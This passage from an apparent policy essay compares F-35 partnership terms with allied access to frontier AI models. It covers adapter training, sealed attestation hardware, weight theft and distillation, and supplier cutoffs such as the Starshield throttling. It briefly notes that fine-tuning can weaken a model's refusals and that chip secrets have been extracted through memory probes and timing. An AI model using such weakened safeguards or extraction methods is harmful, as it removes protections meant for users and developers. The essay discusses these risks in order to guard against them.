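To train the adapter, a computer gives the model one of the old reports and compares the model's draft with the officer's corrected version. It then works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how each number in B and A should change. This calculation uses all the original weights, which the computer must hold in memory but does not change, so Norway could not train the adapter with B and A alone.

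The simplest option is to train on the developer's computers, but Norway would then have to send its 5,000 reports abroad. Under an arrangement like the F-35 program's, Norwegian staff would prepare the examples and test the results at a laboratory in the United States. This would give them more control, though the reports would still leave Norway. To train at home, Norway would need either the weights or sealed hardware that could use the weights without revealing them.

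Norway could keep the finished adapter, but, like an F-35 mission data load, it would work only with the version of the core it was made for. The 5,000 corrected reports would be worth more to Norway than the adapter, because it could use them to train a new adapter for the next version.

The developer would also want some control over adapters. A bad mission data file mainly harms the country that made it, but further training can unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Washington would probably insist on testing each adapter before a partner used it. The June dispute over Fable 5 concerned an apparent flaw in its safeguards, and an ally's adapter that accidentally weakened them could cause another dispute. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests in advance and setting a deadline for the results.

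### A sealed copy in the partner's country

Sealed hardware would come closest to the compiled software on an F-35. It relies on chips that can keep data secret from the people who own the machine:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to a data center in Norway.
2. A chip there calculates a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
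3. The developer checks the signature and the fingerprint. If they belong to a genuine chip running the approved program, it sends a key that only this chip can use to decrypt the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights internally and runs the model. Norwegian staff see the questions and answers but not the weights.

The same hardware could train adapters. Norway would supply the examples, but the developer would have to approve the training program, because a program that could read the weights could also copy them out. Norway could ask to inspect the source code of the approved programs, which need not reveal the weights, to make sure the programs did not send its questions to the United States.

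The main weakness is that the partner would own the building and so have physical access to the chips. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from chips of this kind, for example by attaching probes to the memory or measuring how long operations take. Manufacturers generally do not promise protection against an owner who can take the machine apart, and a government would have laboratories and years to try. Sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the case would help, as would joint guards, similar to the American personnel who keep custody of nuclear bombs at allied bases.

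The two governments would also have to agree on how long the decryption key lasted. If the chip needed a new key every month, the developer could stop the model by withholding the next one, so Norway would be accepting a kill switch. If the key never expired, the developer could not recall a copy that Norway misused. A key that lasted a year or two would give Norway time to find a replacement for the model without making the arrangement permanent.

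A sealed copy would also solve most of the privacy problem. F-35 operators could remove a pilot's name from a maintenance report and still order a pump. But a coast guard officer who uses a hosted model cannot withhold the question from the server that processes it, and a few weeks of questions might reveal which ships and cables worried Norway most. With a local copy, Norway could keep the logs and send the developer only fault reports and usage totals, after checking them.

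Without updates, the partner's copy would fall behind the developer's newest model. The partner would notice the gap much sooner than a missing F-35 update, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 three months after Mythos 5. The partner would want a right to receive each new version within a fixed time. It would also need a right to keep running the old one so that it could retrain its adapters and test its programs before switching.

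### Stolen weights and copied answers

A thief who stole an AI model's weights would have a working system that needs only suitable chips, while a thief with the F-35's complete source code would still need an engine, airframe and stealth coating. One terabyte of weights could hold a model of 500 billion numbers at two bytes each, and a connection carrying 1 billion bits a second could transmit it in about 2.2 hours. Hackers who broke into F-35 contractors before 2009 reportedly took several terabytes, more than the size of this model. Thirteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model, though a thief would need many more to serve a large number of users.

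Each national copy would also add another site from which the weights could be stolen. If each site had a 2 percent chance of theft in a given year, independent of the others, nine sites (one for the United States and one for each of eight partners) would have about a 17 percent chance of at least one theft that year. The 2 percent is only an illustration, but the added risk explains why a developer might accept one shared site in Europe more readily than eight national ones.

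A strict limit on outgoing data would make theft over a network much slower. A connection limited to 1 million bits a second could still carry about 125,000 characters of text a second, enough for 2,500 people to receive 50 characters a second each. At that speed, copying a terabyte would take about 93 days and use the whole connection, so no one could receive answers during that time. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a storage device, so the site would also need guards and searches.

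Stolen weights also lose value faster than aircraft code. The F-35 will fly for decades, and a weakness in its radar software could remain useful to an enemy for much of that time. An AI model may stay ahead of others for only a few months. The developer could therefore give partners the full weights of an older version once published models matched it, and keep only the newest version sealed. A model unusually good at hacking might need longer protection, since even when old it could still find weaknesses in unrepaired systems.

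Withholding the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers and can give it some of the same abilities. The nearest F-35 parallel is the fear that Russia could learn about the aircraft by watching it on Turkey's S-400 radar, since in both cases ordinary use reveals protected information.

A developer that hosts the model can look for accounts that collect unusually large numbers of answers, but it can't do this if the model runs on a sealed machine in Norway. Instead, an inspector from each country could check a tamper-resistant counter showing how many answers each office had received, without reading the answers. The agreement could also forbid partners to train competing models on the answers. This would be no burden for Norway's coast guard, but it could be a serious one for a country trying to build its own frontier model.

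### How Starshield changed without warning

A developer can cut off a hosted model almost immediately. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The same day, it announced that it was disabling both models for all customers, although the order covered only foreign nationals. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It added that companies might have to control access even when requests come from automated agents and internal tools.

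A supplier can also restrict a service without ending it. In October, Ukrainian forces encountered a speed limit of 160 kilometers an hour on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Faster drones drifted and crashed, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, but slower equipment could still connect. Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption*, reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky considered the speeds sufficient again by 24 October.

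The limit returned in November, this time only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Reports of the date vary from the first week of the month to the 12th. Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* cited two Ukrainian military sources who said on 27 November that the limit was still in force. One of them said it had caused extremely high drone losses on some missions and forced the military to cancel others. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* quoted a named drone officer who described the same problem. Musk said on 18 November that the service's rules had not changed, but the many independent accounts from Ukrainian units make the limits hard to doubt.

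It is much less clear who ordered the limits. Two American officials and a Western official said the October order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior American official replied that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not answer questions about other members of the administration. Mint reported that Musk had ordered the limits and that Trump had asked him to lift them after a backlash. A former American official quoted by Hindustan Times suggested that Musk had acted with Trump's "implicit or explicit" understanding, which could reconcile the two accounts.

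Musk blamed the military and the president, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "We cannot direct a private company." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service. Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Musk on 13 November that SpaceX had still not explained who authorized the restrictions or what contract permitted them, and asked for answers by 30 November.

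An AI developer could restrict a partner just as selectively. It could slow the answers, block certain subjects or send some requests to a weaker model. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported that Fable 5 already passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this as a safeguard, but a developer could use the same method secretly against one country. This would be harder to notice than a drone's lost connection, because a ministry might take a worse answer for an ordinary mistake. Partners should therefore send the model a fixed set of test questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers.

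### Guarantees and local copies

A guarantee of service would need to name the one body that can restrict the model, and to list the permitted reasons for doing so. It should also require notice, perhaps 90 days, except in a real emergency. If the guarantee doesn't name a single body, a partner could end up like Ukraine in October, calling several American departments to find out who had made the decision.

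The Starshield case suggests that a contract can help if somebody powerful enforces it. A US government source told Hindustan Times that SpaceX partly restored the service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance. But Ukraine depended on the Pentagon to complain on its behalf, and the limit came back within weeks. A partner in an AI program should be a party to the contract and be able to claim compensation from both the developer and the US government.

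Even then, the United States would probably insist on the right to stop exports under its own laws, as it did in the F-35 memorandum. A guarantee would give it more to lose from a sudden cutoff and give the partner time to prepare, but could not stop an American government willing to accept those losses.

A sealed local copy would be stronger protection. If its key worked for six months without a connection, it would have outlasted the June ban on Anthropic's models, which ended after 18 days, and the Starshield limits so far. Turkey's exclusion from the F-35 program has already lasted more than seven years, far longer than the key would. Because the American government could not switch off the copy, it would scrutinize each country much more closely before delivery. A partner could still be refused, but the refusal would be more likely to come before it had built its services around the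 model.

Partners could also buy the chips and keep them in their own countries. If the developer withdrew the model, they could run another one on the same machines, whereas a customer using a hosted model would first have to find computing capacity while everyone else in its position was looking for it too. The chips would still come mostly from American companies and would eventually need replacing, but a country that already had them would have a few years to arrange something else.

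### What partners could withhold

F-35 partners contributed money, bought hundreds of aircraft and made parts that Lockheed Martin could not quickly replace. Most countries in an AI program would have less to bargain with. The F-35 partners' $4.5 billion contribution to development would be a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies now invest in a year. An AI developer can also finish training a model without waiting for a foreign factory to deliver a part.

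Some countries supply things that AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips use. But stopping these exports would mainly affect chips not yet made, while Washington could cut off access to a hosted model the same day. A partner that stopped its exports would also damage its own industry, as Turkey would have done by withholding its F-35 parts.

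Partners could apply pressure more quickly if the developer's own computers were in their countries. A data center in Norway that served customers across Europe would need Norwegian electricity and be subject to Norwegian law. If the developer cut off the Norwegian government, Norway could threaten to close the site or take over its power supply. The developer might build elsewhere in response, so the threat would work best if the center was large and the developer had few spare chips.

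Customers also have some power. Anthropic's shutdown in June was costly for the company, and critics argued that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that foreign militaries were reconsidering contracts with SpaceX after the Starshield limits. But lost business hurts a supplier slowly and may not affect the official who gave the order.

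Allied governments would be harder to cut off separately if they used exactly the same service as American customers. In June Anthropic's American users lost access too, which gave them a reason to want the order lifted. That protection lasted only two weeks, because the US government then let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 before foreigners could. Sharing a service offers little protection once the developer can sort its users by nationality.

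### Using another model

A country that gives up the F-35 has to accept a less capable fighter for many years. Losing access to a shared AI system may be a much smaller loss, because several developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If that is right, a partner that lost access to the shared model could download a free one about as good as what it had been using four months earlier, and nobody could withdraw that copy.

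The strongest objection to accepting F-35 terms for AI is that a partner would give up control over its system for a lead of a few months. Anthropic said other publicly available models could find the software weaknesses cited in the government's complaint about Fable 5. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the claim is plausible for weaknesses it described as minor and already known.

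The gap can be much larger on some tasks than the four-month average. In cybersecurity even a short lead can matter, because a country wants to find the holes in its systems before an attacker does. Many of the developers trying to close the gap are Chinese, and some governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model in a defense ministry, even on their own computers. The gap could also widen if companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

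Open models would therefore serve some partners best as a reserve. The coast guard could keep one on its own chips and use it for real work one day a month, so that staff found problems before an emergency. The coast guard's documents and most of its instructions would carry over with few changes. Engineers would need to train a new adapter because the existing one was trained for different weights, but they could do this in Norway with the same 5,000 reports, without asking anyone's permission.
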